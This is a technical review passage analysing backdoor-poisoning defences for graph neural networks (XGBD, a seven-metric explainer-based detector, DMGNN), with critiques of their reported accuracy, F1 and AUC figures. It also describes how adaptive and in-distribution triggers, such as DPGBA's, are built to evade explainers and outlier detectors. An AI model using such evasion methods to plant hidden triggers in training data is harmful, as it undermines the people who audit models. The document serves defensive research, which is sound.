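The idea that poisoned data is easier to fit than clean data comes from image classification. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs, with nine different attacks. They tracked the training loss, which is high when the model gives an image's label a low probability. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of them, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a simple and reliable cue for the target label, so the model learns it early.

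The simplest way to use this is to train briefly and flag the graphs with the lowest loss. Guan and colleagues tried it on AIDS and on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein structures in six classes, with 10% of the training graphs poisoned. They stopped after one epoch, when the average gap was widest, and selected the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Only 28.57% of the selected AIDS graphs and 38.23% of the selected ENZYMES graphs were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection, so the loss helps somewhat. But because the method selected as many graphs as the attacker had poisoned, it also missed 71% of the poisoned graphs on AIDS and 62% on ENZYMES.

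Plain low-loss filtering can also perform poorly on images. This casts doubt on Guan and colleagues' suggestion that the method works on images and fails on graphs because a subgraph trigger is harder to learn than a patch of pixels. Li and colleagues had already called the method ineffective. With a simple grid pattern as the trigger, they selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. Precision was 26% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, but 89% on a set of traffic signs. They explain that some poisoned images can have a high loss even when the average loss of poisoned images is low, and that many clean images also reach a low loss with enough training. Both problems could arise just as easily with graphs.

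### From a suspect graph to a flag

XGBD computes the loss on an explanation instead of the whole graph, and it trains the model in a way meant to keep the loss on clean graphs high. Guan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Train a helper model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poisoned graphs, with a special loss function called the trap loss.
2. For each training graph, use an explainer (SubgraphX by default) to find the most important subgraph with at most $\Omega$ nodes. The limit $\Omega$ is 4 for MUTAG and AIDS and 6 for ENZYMES.
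3. Add every node that is one step away from this subgraph, with the edges that connect it to the subgraph. Call the result $\tilde{G}$.
4. Run the helper model on $\tilde{G}$ and compute the loss for the label $y$ recorded in the dataset.
5. Flag the graph if the loss is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.00001:

$$\ell(\tilde{G}, y) = -\log f_\theta(\tilde{G})_y \le \tau$$

XGBD flags a graph only if the model, given some fragment of it, assigns the recorded label a probability of at least 0.99999. For a poisoned graph, the recorded label is the attacker's, which the trigger supports. The method works only on training data, because a graph that arrives while the model is in use has no recorded label.

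The size limit in step 2 makes the explanation useful. Without it, the explainer could return the whole graph, and the loss on the explanation would be the ordinary training loss. Suppose the limit is four atoms and the label of a clean molecule depends on ten. Four of those ten might give the label a probability of only 0.70, which is a loss of 0.36. A four-atom trigger fits within the limit, so the loss on a triggered molecule stays close to zero. With a limit of two atoms, the explainer could include only half the trigger, and with a limit of twelve, it could include all the evidence in the clean molecule.

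Guan and colleagues justify a small limit by arguing that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. Their limits are also close to the sizes of the triggers they tested, which had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, or about four for MUTAG, three for AIDS and six or seven for ENZYMES. A real defender would not know these sizes. The match may matter less than it seems, because XGBD became more stable on MUTAG as the trigger grew from 15% to 40% of the graph's size. Step 3 could help here, since the nodes of a dense trigger are mostly neighbours of one another, and adding neighbours can recover nodes that the explainer missed.

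However, step 3 also restores evidence to clean graphs, and it restores more in dense graphs. By a rough calculation from the average number of edges, four connected atoms in a typical MUTAG molecule have about three outside neighbours, so the model receives around 7 of 18 atoms. Six connected nodes in a typical ENZYMES graph can have up to 13 outside neighbours, so the model could receive up to 19 of 33 nodes.

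### The trap loss

The helper model should fit poisoned graphs well and clean graphs only moderately. Guan and colleagues therefore replace the usual loss $\ell$ with

$$L_{trap} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \gamma)^2\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

The trap loss is smallest when every graph has a loss of 0.5, which means the model gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.61. A graph with a loss of 2 contributes 2.25 to the average, a graph with a loss of 0.5 contributes nothing, and a graph with a loss of 0 contributes 0.25. Training therefore pushes losses below 0.5 back up. A model that minimised the trap loss perfectly would also give poisoned graphs a loss of 0.5, so their losses would no longer differ from those of clean graphs.

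Guan and colleagues say that the loss on poisoned graphs keeps falling below 0.5 because these graphs are easier to learn. Li and colleagues, who introduced the technique for images, give much the same explanation. But ease of learning only explains why the loss on a poisoned graph reaches 0.5 sooner, not why it keeps falling once training begins to push it up.

The gradient suggests a possible answer. Consider the raw score that the model gives the recorded label before it converts scores into probabilities. If we look at one graph alone, a step of gradient descent on the trap loss changes this score in proportion to

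$$2(\ell - \gamma)\,(1 - e^{-\ell})$$

A positive value lowers the loss and a negative value raises it. The expression is 2.59 at a loss of 2, -0.076 at a loss of 0.1 and -0.00001 at a loss of 0.00001. If a graph's loss drops far below 0.5 in a few large steps, training therefore barely raises it again. Poisoned graphs might show such a drop because they share a trigger, so fitting each one helps the model fit the others. The squared form makes the drop less likely, though, because it lowers the loss less strongly as the loss approaches 0.5. Li and colleagues used $\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot\ell$, which lowers the loss at full strength until it crosses the threshold.

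Guan and colleagues ran an ablation that added the components one at a time, and the trap loss contributed little. The final row matches their result for random triggers on MUTAG, so the other rows probably come from the same test.

| Components | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss on the whole graph | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 |
| Loss on the explanation | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
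| Explanation and neighbours | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Explanation, neighbours and trap loss | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.08 |

The explanation accounts for 0.11 of the total AUC gain of 0.13. The trap loss adds 0.01, which is less than the spread of 0.05 to 0.08 between runs. The trap loss also raises accuracy by 0.03, which is again within the spread.

XGBD's lead over Jiang and Li's detector on random MUTAG triggers depends on neither the trap loss nor SubgraphX alone. Jiang and Li's detector had an AUC of 0.61, while XGBD scored 0.93 without the trap loss. XGBD scored the same with the trap loss when GNNExplainer replaced SubgraphX, and GNNExplainer was also the explainer Guan and colleagues had used for Jiang and Li's detector. They credit the trap loss for the lead, but these results make the score itself and the size limit more likely causes.

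The trap was much more useful for images, where it raised Li and colleagues' precision to 100% on all three datasets. But they selected only 1% of the images when 10% were poisoned, so only the most extreme tenth of the poisoned images had to stand out. XGBD, by contrast, is meant to find all the poisoned graphs.

### Detection results in 2023

Guan and colleagues tested XGBD on the same datasets and attacks as Jiang and Li's detector. Its accuracy ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 and its AUC from 0.74 to 0.96. The table compares XGBD with a baseline adapted from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which trains for 20 epochs and flags the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. When the attacker put triggers on the nodes that an explainer had ranked highest, XGBD's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.90.

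| Dataset | Trigger | Low-loss accuracy | Low-loss AUC | XGBD accuracy | XGBD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Random | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG | Tailored | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| AIDS | Random | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| AIDS | Tailored | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| ENZYMES | Random | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ENZYMES | Tailored | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

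Guan and colleagues write the baseline's training loss as $(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$, without the sign function that Li and colleagues used. With $\gamma = 0.5$, this equals $(\ell - 0.25)^2 - 0.0625$, which is XGBD's trap loss with a threshold of 0.25 and a constant subtracted. If they ran the baseline in this form, comparing it with XGBD mainly shows the effect of adding the explanation. Measured by AUC, the explanation helps considerably on MUTAG and ENZYMES and hurts on AIDS.

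Flagging nothing would again score 0.90, and any accuracy above that comes from flagging more poisoned graphs than clean ones:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 0.90 + \frac{TP - FP}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of graphs. At an accuracy of 0.98, XGBD flagged eight more poisoned graphs than clean ones per 100 graphs. That means an F1 of about 0.90, which is a strong result. At 0.92 the difference is only two. The detector might have caught a fifth of the poisoned graphs without any false alarms, for an F1 of 0.33, or all of them with eight false alarms per 100 graphs, for an F1 of 0.71. The low-loss baseline scored only 0.89, yet about 45% of the graphs it flagged were poisoned.

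On AIDS with tailored triggers, XGBD had a high accuracy of 0.96 but an AUC of only 0.74. The accuracy means that it caught at least 60% of the poisoned graphs. If it ranked those ahead of nearly all the clean graphs, the AUC could be this low only if the graphs it missed ranked worse than chance. This would make sense if the explainer failed to find their triggers. The rest of a poisoned graph supports its original label, so a fragment without the trigger fits the attacker's label badly and has a high loss. XGBD then classifies the graph as clean with particular confidence.

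Guan and colleagues also plot one distribution in which all the poisoned subgraphs have a loss below 0.005 and over 99% of the clean ones have a higher loss. This would give an AUC above 0.99, which is higher than any average AUC they report, so the plot probably shows a favourable case.

The XGBD paper set the threshold at 0.00001 because the poisoned graphs had losses near zero and the clean ones did not, so the choice relied on knowing which graphs were poisoned. The paper reports that accuracy stays stable for a wide range of thresholds below 0.01, but this is weak evidence because a threshold so strict that it flagged nothing would still have an accuracy of 0.90. XGBD avoids the need for clean graphs, but the paper leaves choosing the threshold automatically to future work, so a defender has no tested way to adjust it for a new dataset.

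### Three explainers compared

XGBD can use any explainer that returns a subgraph. The AUCs below are unweighted means over the nine combinations of dataset and attack, and the times are in seconds per graph.

| Explainer | Mean AUC | MUTAG | AIDS | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.87 | 25.62 | 23.21 | 87.81 |
| PGExplainer | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.82 | 6.11 | 5.98 | 6.35 |

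Guan and colleagues prefer SubgraphX because it had the best average rank, but PGExplainer had a higher AUC in four of the nine tests, including all three with tailored triggers. At these speeds, SubgraphX would take almost 13 hours to explain 2,000 AIDS graphs, while PGExplainer would take 21 minutes. A defender could run the explanations in parallel, but SubgraphX would still need far more computing time for a difference of 0.02 in AUC, so PGExplainer is the better choice for most audits.

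The exact averages are uncertain. Guan and colleagues give SubgraphX's AUC for one AIDS test as 0.84 in one table and 0.87 in another. They also list the same AUCs for MUTAG and ENZYMES in two of the three attacks, with both GNNExplainer (0.80 and 0.85) and PGExplainer (0.81 and 0.92), which may be a copying error.

### The later retest

Downer and colleagues retested XGBD in the same way as ES. Its average F1 was highest, at 0.741, for triggers on nodes of low importance.

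| Attack | Average F1 of XGBD | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | 0.608 | 0.347 (DBLP) | 0.789 (MUTAG) |
| Clean-label | 0.571 | 0.446 (DBLP) | 0.696 (PROTEINS) |
| Motif | 0.193 | 0.074 (DBLP) | 0.247 (MUTAG) |
| TRAP | 0.450 | 0.337 (IMDB-BINARY) | 0.536 (IMDB-MULTI) |
| Adaptive | 0.392 | 0.195 (PROTEINS) | 0.689 (DBLP) |

XGBD beat ES alone on random and clean-label triggers but lost to it on motif, TRAP and adaptive triggers. The large lead that Guan and colleagues found therefore did not hold across a wider range of attacks.

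As with ES, the accuracy of the strictest combined detector can be used to estimate the score from flagging every graph. The estimates are about 0.64 for random triggers, 0.73 for motifs and 0.62 for adaptive triggers, all higher than XGBD's averages. XGBD would have found few motif triggers even if it had raised no false alarms. If its F1 of 0.193 on motifs is treated as the result of a single test, it caught somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of them.

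Motifs are a natural weak point for XGBD because they are common patterns that clean graphs with other labels are likely to contain too. A model trained on the same pattern with several labels is unlikely to give the target label a probability of 0.99999 based on the pattern alone. The adaptive attack instead interferes with the explanation by choosing trigger edges that GNNExplainer ranks as unimportant.

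The retest may not contradict the 2023 results on the datasets they share. For random triggers in AIDS, Guan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.93, which could correspond to any F1 from 0.46 to 0.74, and Downer and colleagues measured 0.708. On MUTAG, F1 fell from about 0.90 to 0.789. Downer and colleagues included triggers with as few as 1% of the possible edges, while Guan and colleagues used at least 50%. A 12-node trigger at 1% density usually has one edge or none, so an explainer has no compact subgraph to find.

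DBLP, a set of small citation networks, had the lowest score for random triggers. Its average graph has 10 nodes and 20 edges, so four connected nodes and their neighbours would usually cover most of it. If Downer and colleagues used a similar size limit, XGBD was computing something close to the ordinary training loss. This could explain the low score only in part, because DBLP had the highest score for adaptive triggers. Downer and colleagues do not report XGBD's explainer, size limit or threshold, so poor settings could also account for some of the gap.

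### After the flag

*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence mainly for node classification, questions both of XGBD's assumptions. It argues that GNNs also rely on small subgraphs to classify normal nodes, and that the fast drop in loss on poisoned images may not occur with nodes that share edges. It adds that the results depend on the choice of explainer and that explaining every node separately takes too long.

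*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) classes XGBD as a method that detects a backdoor but does not remove the trigger. A defender could delete the flagged graphs and train a new model on the rest. Guan and colleagues do not report how well this works, but experiments on images suggest that the detector would have to find almost all the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested at low poisoning rates had an ASR of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the images poisoned. If 10% of a dataset were poisoned, a detector that caught 95% of the poisoned images would still leave about 0.5% of the dataset poisoned.

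Li and colleagues also tested deletion directly, with 10% of the images poisoned. Deleting the 1% of images that looked most suspicious and retraining from scratch left the ASR at 100%. Deleting 20% lowered it to 11%, and clean accuracy was still 86%. If graphs behave the same way, a defender who plans to retrain should use a much looser threshold than 0.00001 and accept losing some clean graphs. That loss would be more harmful on a dataset like MUTAG, which has only 188 graphs.

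## A detector that combines seven measurements from the explanation process

ES and XGBD each use a single score to classify a graph. Downer and colleagues found that no single score worked for all the triggers and datasets they tried, so they built a detector that combines seven measurements. It runs GNNExplainer on each graph in a suspect training set, takes these measurements, and compares them with the same measurements on clean graphs. It flags the graph if enough of the seven look suspicious.

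The first version, from March 2024, tested random triggers and an adaptive attack on five datasets. The current version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, covers six datasets and more attacks, and includes the retests of ES and XGBD described earlier. It probably appeared around September 2025, because the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work, set 23 September 2026 as the release date for its free copy and normally allows journals a delay of up to a year.

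### Explanations that only partly recover the trigger

In 2024, Downer and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations captured significant parts of some triggers but often included clean parts of the graph too. A defender therefore could not reliably identify the trigger from the explanatory subgraph alone and would need further measurements. To check whether other explainers did better, the researchers applied PGExplainer and Captum to one poisoned graph from each dataset.

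On the MUTAG molecule, Captum kept some parts of the trigger and some clean parts, with no obvious pattern. On the AIDS molecule, it kept everything. On the graph from PROTEINS, a set of protein structures labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes, it kept the trigger's nodes but dropped every edge. This last explanation could have helped a defender locate the trigger but not see how the attacker had connected it.

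On DBLP, Captum kept all four trigger nodes but also 15 of the 21 clean nodes, so it barely narrowed the search. A random choice of 19 of the 25 nodes would include all four trigger nodes about 31% of the time. Captum also kept only a few edges, none of which belonged to the trigger. PGExplainer did not isolate the trigger in any of the five graphs.

Five graphs are too few to estimate how often an explainer recovers a trigger. GNNExplainer's settings may also have contributed to its poor results. Downer and colleagues weighted its size penalties at 0.0001 and its indecision penalties at 1. In the loss function described earlier, keeping all 20 edges of a typical MUTAG molecule would add 0.002, while leaving a single edge at a weight of 0.5 would add 0.69. The explainer can therefore keep clean edges with almost no penalty, and a stronger size penalty might have produced more compact explanations.

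### The seven measurements

The detector doesn't need the explanation to match the trigger. It only needs the explanation, or the process that produced it, to differ measurably between poisoned and clean graphs. The seven measurements are:

1. Prediction confidence is the probability of the model's top label when the model receives only the explanatory subgraph. It should be high for a poisoned graph because the trigger is enough to produce the target label. XGBD relies on the same idea.
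2. Explainability is a version of ES. It should be high for the reason Jiang and Li gave: the trigger is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.
3. Connectivity measures how well the nodes in the explanatory subgraph are connected. An explanation that recovers a compact trigger should hold together better than one that collects evidence from all over a clean graph.
4. Subgraph node degree variance (SNDV) is the variance in the number of neighbours among the nodes of the explanatory subgraph. A trigger can change it because its edges follow a different pattern from the rest of the graph.
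5. Node degree variance (NDV) is the same quantity for the whole graph. It is the only one of the seven that ignores the explanation.
6. Elbow is the point at which GNNExplainer's loss stops falling steeply and levels off. A trigger that dominates the prediction can change how quickly the explainer settles on a mask.
7. Curvature measures how sharply the loss curve bends. A dominant trigger can affect it for the same reason.

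In an invented example, a ring of 18 atoms has an NDV of zero because every atom has two neighbours. If an attacker connects every pair among four adjacent atoms, NDV rises to 0.44. Removing all the bonds among those four atoms instead has the same effect, so NDV can reveal a sparse trigger as well as a dense one. The change would be harder to see in a network where some nodes already have many more neighbours than others.

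For the first version, Downer and colleagues used GNNExplainer to explain the label recorded in the dataset, which can differ from the label the model predicts. When a poisoned graph has a false label, GNNExplainer therefore searches for whatever supports the label the attacker chose. This suits an audit of training data, but after deployment the defender would have to explain the model's prediction instead.

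An appendix to the first version also gives a coarser formula for ES. It uses only whether the model's label is right or wrong, so a single graph can only score -1, 0 or 1. If more than a quarter of the clean graphs score 1, the 75th percentile is 1, so no graph can exceed it and ES would never count as suspicious.

### Loss curves that change direction

The two loss-curve measurements were unreliable for small triggers. A weak trigger barely affects the explainer's loss, so the curve for a poisoned graph looks much like the curve for a clean one. A measurement that normally rises for poisoned graphs can then fall instead, or the reverse, and a threshold that checks only one direction misses the trigger.

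Downer and colleagues therefore replaced the raw Elbow and Curvature values with their distance from the clean average:

$$d_i = \frac{m_i - \bar{m}_{clean}}{\sigma_{clean}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the value for training graph $i$, and $\bar{m}_{clean}$ and $\sigma_{clean}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the clean validation graphs. Suppose the loss on clean graphs levels off after 30 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A graph whose loss levels off after 18 steps has a distance of -2.4, and one that takes 40 steps has a distance of 2.

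As printed, the formula cannot solve the problem. It subtracts one fixed number from every value and divides the result by another, so the order of the graphs stays the same and a percentile threshold would flag the same graphs as before. Downer and colleagues describe the score as the magnitude of the deviation, so they presumably used the absolute value. With the absolute value, the two graphs in the example score 2.4 and 2, and both stand out.

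With this change, both measurements worked better on random triggers, especially small ones. Against the adaptive attack, the distance version improved Elbow but not Curvature, probably because adaptive triggers affected the model strongly even when they were small.

### Thresholds and votes

The detector computes seven measurements on a set of clean validation graphs, 50 by default. It sets each measurement's threshold at the 75th percentile of these clean values, or at the 25th if low values are suspicious. A measurement beyond its threshold counts as positive, and the detector flags any graph with at least $k$ positive measurements.

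Each measurement alone is positive for a quarter of clean graphs, and the vote is meant to keep these from becoming false alarms. How well this works depends on how much the measurements overlap. The table shows the share of clean graphs the detector would flag if the seven measurements were statistically independent, next to the average F1 for 529 random attacks in the 2024 version.

| Positive measurements required | Clean graphs flagged if independent | Average F1, random triggers |
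|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.718 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.782 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.794 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.696 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.460 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.169 |
| 7 | below 0.01% | 0.017 |

The seven measurements are not independent. For example, Elbow and Curvature come from the same curve, and prediction confidence and ES both depend on how the model classifies the explanatory subgraph. If all seven always agreed, the detector would flag a quarter of clean graphs no matter how many positives it required. When it requires three, the false positive rate is about 25% under either independence or perfect agreement, so 25% is a reasonable guess for the real rate.

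The real rate could still be higher, because models are often more confident about graphs they trained on than about unseen graphs, such as those in the validation set. More than a quarter of clean training graphs could therefore exceed the validation threshold for prediction confidence.

The best required number also depends on the percentile. For triggers whose edges are placed at random, Downer and colleagues found that it was five with thresholds at the median, three at the 75th percentile and one at the 95th. If the measurements were independent, these rules would flag 23%, 24% and 30% of clean graphs. Stricter thresholds with a lower required number can therefore give a similar false alarm rate.

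### Attacks used in the tests

Downer and colleagues used the MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP and IMDB-BINARY datasets, and later added IMDB-MULTI. They trained classifiers with three GNN designs, GCN, GIN and GAT, which differ in how a node combines information from its neighbours. The models in the first version had two to four layers and trained for 150 to 600 epochs.

The attacks poisoned 20% of the training graphs, twice the highest rate Zhang and colleagues had used, to make sure the backdoor was strong. The random triggers came from three standard methods for generating graphs. The first joins each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. The second produces small-world networks, in which a few shortcuts link distant nodes, and the third produces networks with a few highly connected hubs.

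Most triggers had 2 to 12 nodes. Twelve nodes is about two thirds of the average MUTAG molecule, three quarters of the average AIDS molecule, and more than the entire average DBLP graph. On IMDB-BINARY, the triggers in the first version had 26 to 36 nodes because smaller ones did not work well. The average IMDB-BINARY graph has 20 nodes, so these triggers could fit only into unusually large graphs unless the attacker added nodes.

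F1 rose with both trigger size and ASR, so averages that include these large triggers probably overstate how well the detector finds small ones. However, the triggers that were hardest to detect also tended to be less effective.

### Comparison with flagging every graph

In the current version, the seven-metric detector had an average F1 of 0.809 on random triggers and 0.828 on clean-label triggers. Its best score on a single dataset was 0.911. Both averages are well above those of ES and XGBD, but the scores also depend on how many of the tested graphs carried a trigger.

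As before, the accuracy of the detector's strictest setting approximates the share of clean graphs. This accuracy was about 0.53 for random triggers and 0.12 for clean-label triggers. If $p$ is the share of poisoned graphs, flagging every graph gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from the accuracy figures, not a published result.

| Attack | Seven-metric detector | XGBD | ES | Flagging everything (estimate) |
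|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | 0.809 | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.828 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.93 |

On random triggers, the seven-metric detector clearly beats the trivial one. The estimate of 0.64 is close to the 0.67 expected for an even split, and plots in the first version show 30 clean and 30 poisoned training graphs for each dataset.

On clean-label triggers, the detector had a lower F1 score than flagging every graph would have produced. It could still be useful, because F1 is barely affected by false alarms when only about one graph in eight is clean. If the average is treated as a single test, an F1 of 0.828 could mean that the detector caught 71% of the poisoned graphs with no false alarms, or that it caught 81% and wrongly flagged every clean graph. Either way, it missed at least 19% of the poisoned graphs. AUC, or separate rates for missed triggers and false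 alarms, would show which case is closer to the truth.

On motif triggers, ES fell far below the estimate of 0.73 for flagging everything, as XGBD did.

The combined detector gives every measurement an equal vote, which could explain why ES alone beat it against TRAP on the IMDB datasets. If ES flags a poisoned graph but most of the other measurements do not, the detector still classifies the graph as clean. A weighted vote could give the better measurements more influence, but the defender would need to know which ones they were.

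### What the scores mean for an audit

A real training set usually contains a smaller share of poisoned graphs than these tests did. The result for random triggers allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the detector wrongly flags 25% of clean graphs, an F1 of 0.809 implies that it catches about 87% of the poisoned ones.

Suppose a defender uses the detector on the 2,000 graphs in the AIDS dataset, 200 of which are poisoned. It would flag about 174 poisoned graphs and 450 clean ones, so only 28% of the flagged graphs would be poisoned. F1 would fall to about 0.42, compared with 0.18 for flagging every graph.

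Deleting the flagged graphs would leave about 26 poisoned graphs among 1,376, or 1.9%. This may be enough to plant the backdoor again when the defender retrains the model, since 0.5% was enough for several of the image attacks described earlier. Requiring fewer positive measurements would remove more poisoned graphs, but also more clean ones.

The detector needs a modest amount of computation, nearly all of it to run the explainer. GNNExplainer would take about three hours and 20 minutes to process 2,000 AIDS graphs at the speed Guan and colleagues measured. PGExplainer would be faster, but it trains one network for all the graphs, so it doesn't produce a separate loss curve for each. Integrated gradients has no loss curve at all. A defender who switched to either method would have to drop or replace Elbow and Curvature.

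### Choosing the required number without labels

Downer and colleagues chose the best required number by comparing the detector's decisions with the true labels. A defender has no such labels, and the best number varied between datasets. These are the F1 scores for random triggers in the 2024 version:

| Dataset | 2 required | 3 required | 4 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.722 | 0.876 | 0.906 |
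| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.671 |
| PROTEINS | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.557 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.586 |

A fixed rule does fairly well. Always requiring three gives a mean F1 of 0.792, compared with 0.818 when choosing the best of the three columns for each dataset. Downer and colleagues recommended two for use across attack types because it worked best against their adaptive attack and was only slightly worse than three on random triggers. On MUTAG, however, requiring two instead of four lowers F1 by 0.18.

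The detector did much better on some datasets than on others. Its best F1 on IMDB-BINARY was 0.704, not far above the estimated average for flagging every graph. Its best F1 on MUTAG was 0.906, which may be an even larger improvement over flagging every graph than that average implies. When only one of the seven measurements had to be positive, which should flag most graphs, F1 was just 0.555 on MUTAG but at least 0.695 on each of the other datasets. This suggests that a smaller share of the tested MUTAG graphs were poisoned, which would also lower the score for flagging every graph.

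The detector can also work with fewer clean graphs. With 20 instead of 50, the best average F1 on random triggers was 0.76, when two positives were required. The best number of required positives again varied by dataset. It was four on MUTAG, where F1 was 0.94, and one on DBLP, where F1 was 0.72. Smaller validation sets make the thresholds less reliable. If a threshold is meant to flag 25% of clean graphs, the actual share would typically be off by about 10 percentage points with 20 validation graphs and 6 with 50.

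A defender could choose the required number without poisoned examples by setting aside more clean graphs and counting how many the detector flags. This would control false alarms, but the defender still would not know how many triggers the detector misses.

### How much the explanation contributes

In the first version, the usefulness of each measurement varied widely between datasets. For random triggers, connectivity was the worst of the seven on PROTEINS and the best on IMDB-BINARY. Downer and colleagues plotted two examples, one on AIDS with a 10-node trigger and one on PROTEINS with a 12-node trigger. In both, prediction confidence and NDV separated poisoned graphs from clean ones especially well, while ES was less effective.

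NDV needs no explainer, so its strong results make it unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the explanations. *Stealthy yet Effective* (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025) reports that existing attacks on graph classification use trigger subgraphs that rarely occur in clean data and false labels that do not fit the rest of the graph. Both anomalies make poisoned graphs easy for ordinary anomaly detectors to find. Some of the graphs that the seven-metric detector catches might therefore be just as easy to catch without an explanation. Comparing the detector with NDV and a few other simple graph statistics would be a good way to test this.

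Wang et al. also designed an attack that avoids both anomalies. It keeps the original labels and trains its triggers to resemble structures in the clean data, and they report high attack success and much better stealth. If such triggers also leave NDV close to normal, the detector would have to rely on the six measurements that use the explanation.

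## DMGNN: from explanation to removing the backdoor from the model

The seven-metric detector can flag suspicious graphs, but it leaves the trigger in place. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, October 2024) tries to find the trigger and delete it from the data. It defends node classifiers against attacks in which the attacker attaches a few new nodes to an existing node and changes that node's label to the target label. DMGNN searches for the trigger using counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to predict something else.

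### The smallest change that alters the prediction

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that alters the model's prediction. A mask such as GNNExplainer's is instead meant to select a small part of the input that preserves the prediction.

In an invented example, a biology paper in a citation network cites three other biology papers. An attacker attaches a triangle of three fake papers to it with a single edge, and the model now labels the paper "physics" with a probability of 0.98. A mask that preserves the prediction would keep four edges (the triangle and the edge that connects it), since these alone give "physics" a probability of 0.97. The counterfactual explanation is only the connecting edge, because deleting it disconnects the triangle and the model labels the paper "biology" again. A defender can use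 the mask to see the trigger's structure and the counterfactual explanation to find the edge to delete.

The mask and the counterfactual explanation also differ when the attacker attaches two triangles. The mask needs to include only one, because one is enough to preserve the label. The counterfactual explanation has to include both connecting edges, because cutting only one leaves the label unchanged. In principle, this avoids the problem that duplicate triggers cause for fidelity.

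However, clean predictions have counterfactual explanations too. Deleting the citations of an ordinary biology paper might change its label. A defender therefore needs further evidence that the edges in a counterfactual explanation came from an attacker.

### Triggers that resemble the training data

Sui and colleagues chose counterfactual explanations because they depend on how a trigger changes the prediction, not on what it looks like. Many defences for node classifiers rely on a trigger's appearance. These defences work against out-of-distribution triggers, whose features differ clearly from those of clean nodes, but in-distribution triggers closely resemble the training data.

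The attack DPGBA, from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024), produces in-distribution triggers by training two networks against each other. A detector learns to distinguish generated triggers from clean data, while a generator learns to make triggers that the detector classifies as clean. The generator is also trained to give its triggers a dominant influence on the nodes they are attached to, so triggers that resemble clean data can still control the prediction.

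Outlier tests work poorly against DPGBA because its triggers look like clean nodes. One common test trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, and removes the nodes it reconstructs badly. In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, this test cut the ASR of two older attacks to 0.04% or less on four datasets, but it left DPGBA's ASR between 92% and 95%. A stricter cut-off would catch more of DPGBA's triggers but also remove many clean nodes.

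However, the same paper found that the average feature values of DPGBA's trigger nodes still differed sharply from those of normal nodes on Pubmed, a citation network. The generator had learned to evade one kind of detector, but a different statistic could still expose its triggers.

### How DMGNN finds and deletes a trigger

DMGNN does not use GNNExplainer. Its loss functions and sampling rule match those of D4Explainer almost symbol for symbol, although Sui and colleagues cite that paper only as background. The method has five steps:

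1. Add and remove edges at random to make a series of increasingly noisy copies of the graph.
2. Train a denoising network to turn the noisy copies into graphs that are close to the original but get a different label from the model.
3. Choose each label in turn and apply the resulting explanations to nodes from other classes. If they consistently flip those nodes to the chosen label, treat it as the target label.
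4. Start from a random graph and use the denoising network to propose cleaner versions. Keep the version with the highest probability for the target label, add slightly less noise than before, and repeat. This is called reverse sampling.
5. Once that probability reaches 0.9, compare the candidate explanations. Delete the one whose removal makes the model most confident in some other label.

The network in step 2 minimises

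$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\big(1 - f(\bar{G})_y\big)\big]$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the reconstructed graph and $y$ is the original label. The counterfactual loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is 3.91 if the model still gives $y$ a probability of 0.98, and 0.11 if the probability falls to 0.10. The distribution loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original graph. Sui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

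Chen and colleagues added the distribution loss to fix a weakness in explainers that only delete edges. In one of their examples, such an explainer removed edges from a graph labelled "tree" until the model labelled it "cycle", although the remaining fragment contained no cycle. The label changed only because the fragment was unlike the training data. The same problem makes fidelity scores unreliable.

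A defender's training data, however, may contain triggers. The distribution loss trains the network to reconstruct the suspect graph, including any trigger edges, so it works against removing those edges. If few nodes are poisoned, the network may learn mostly clean structure, but Sui and colleagues do not examine this.

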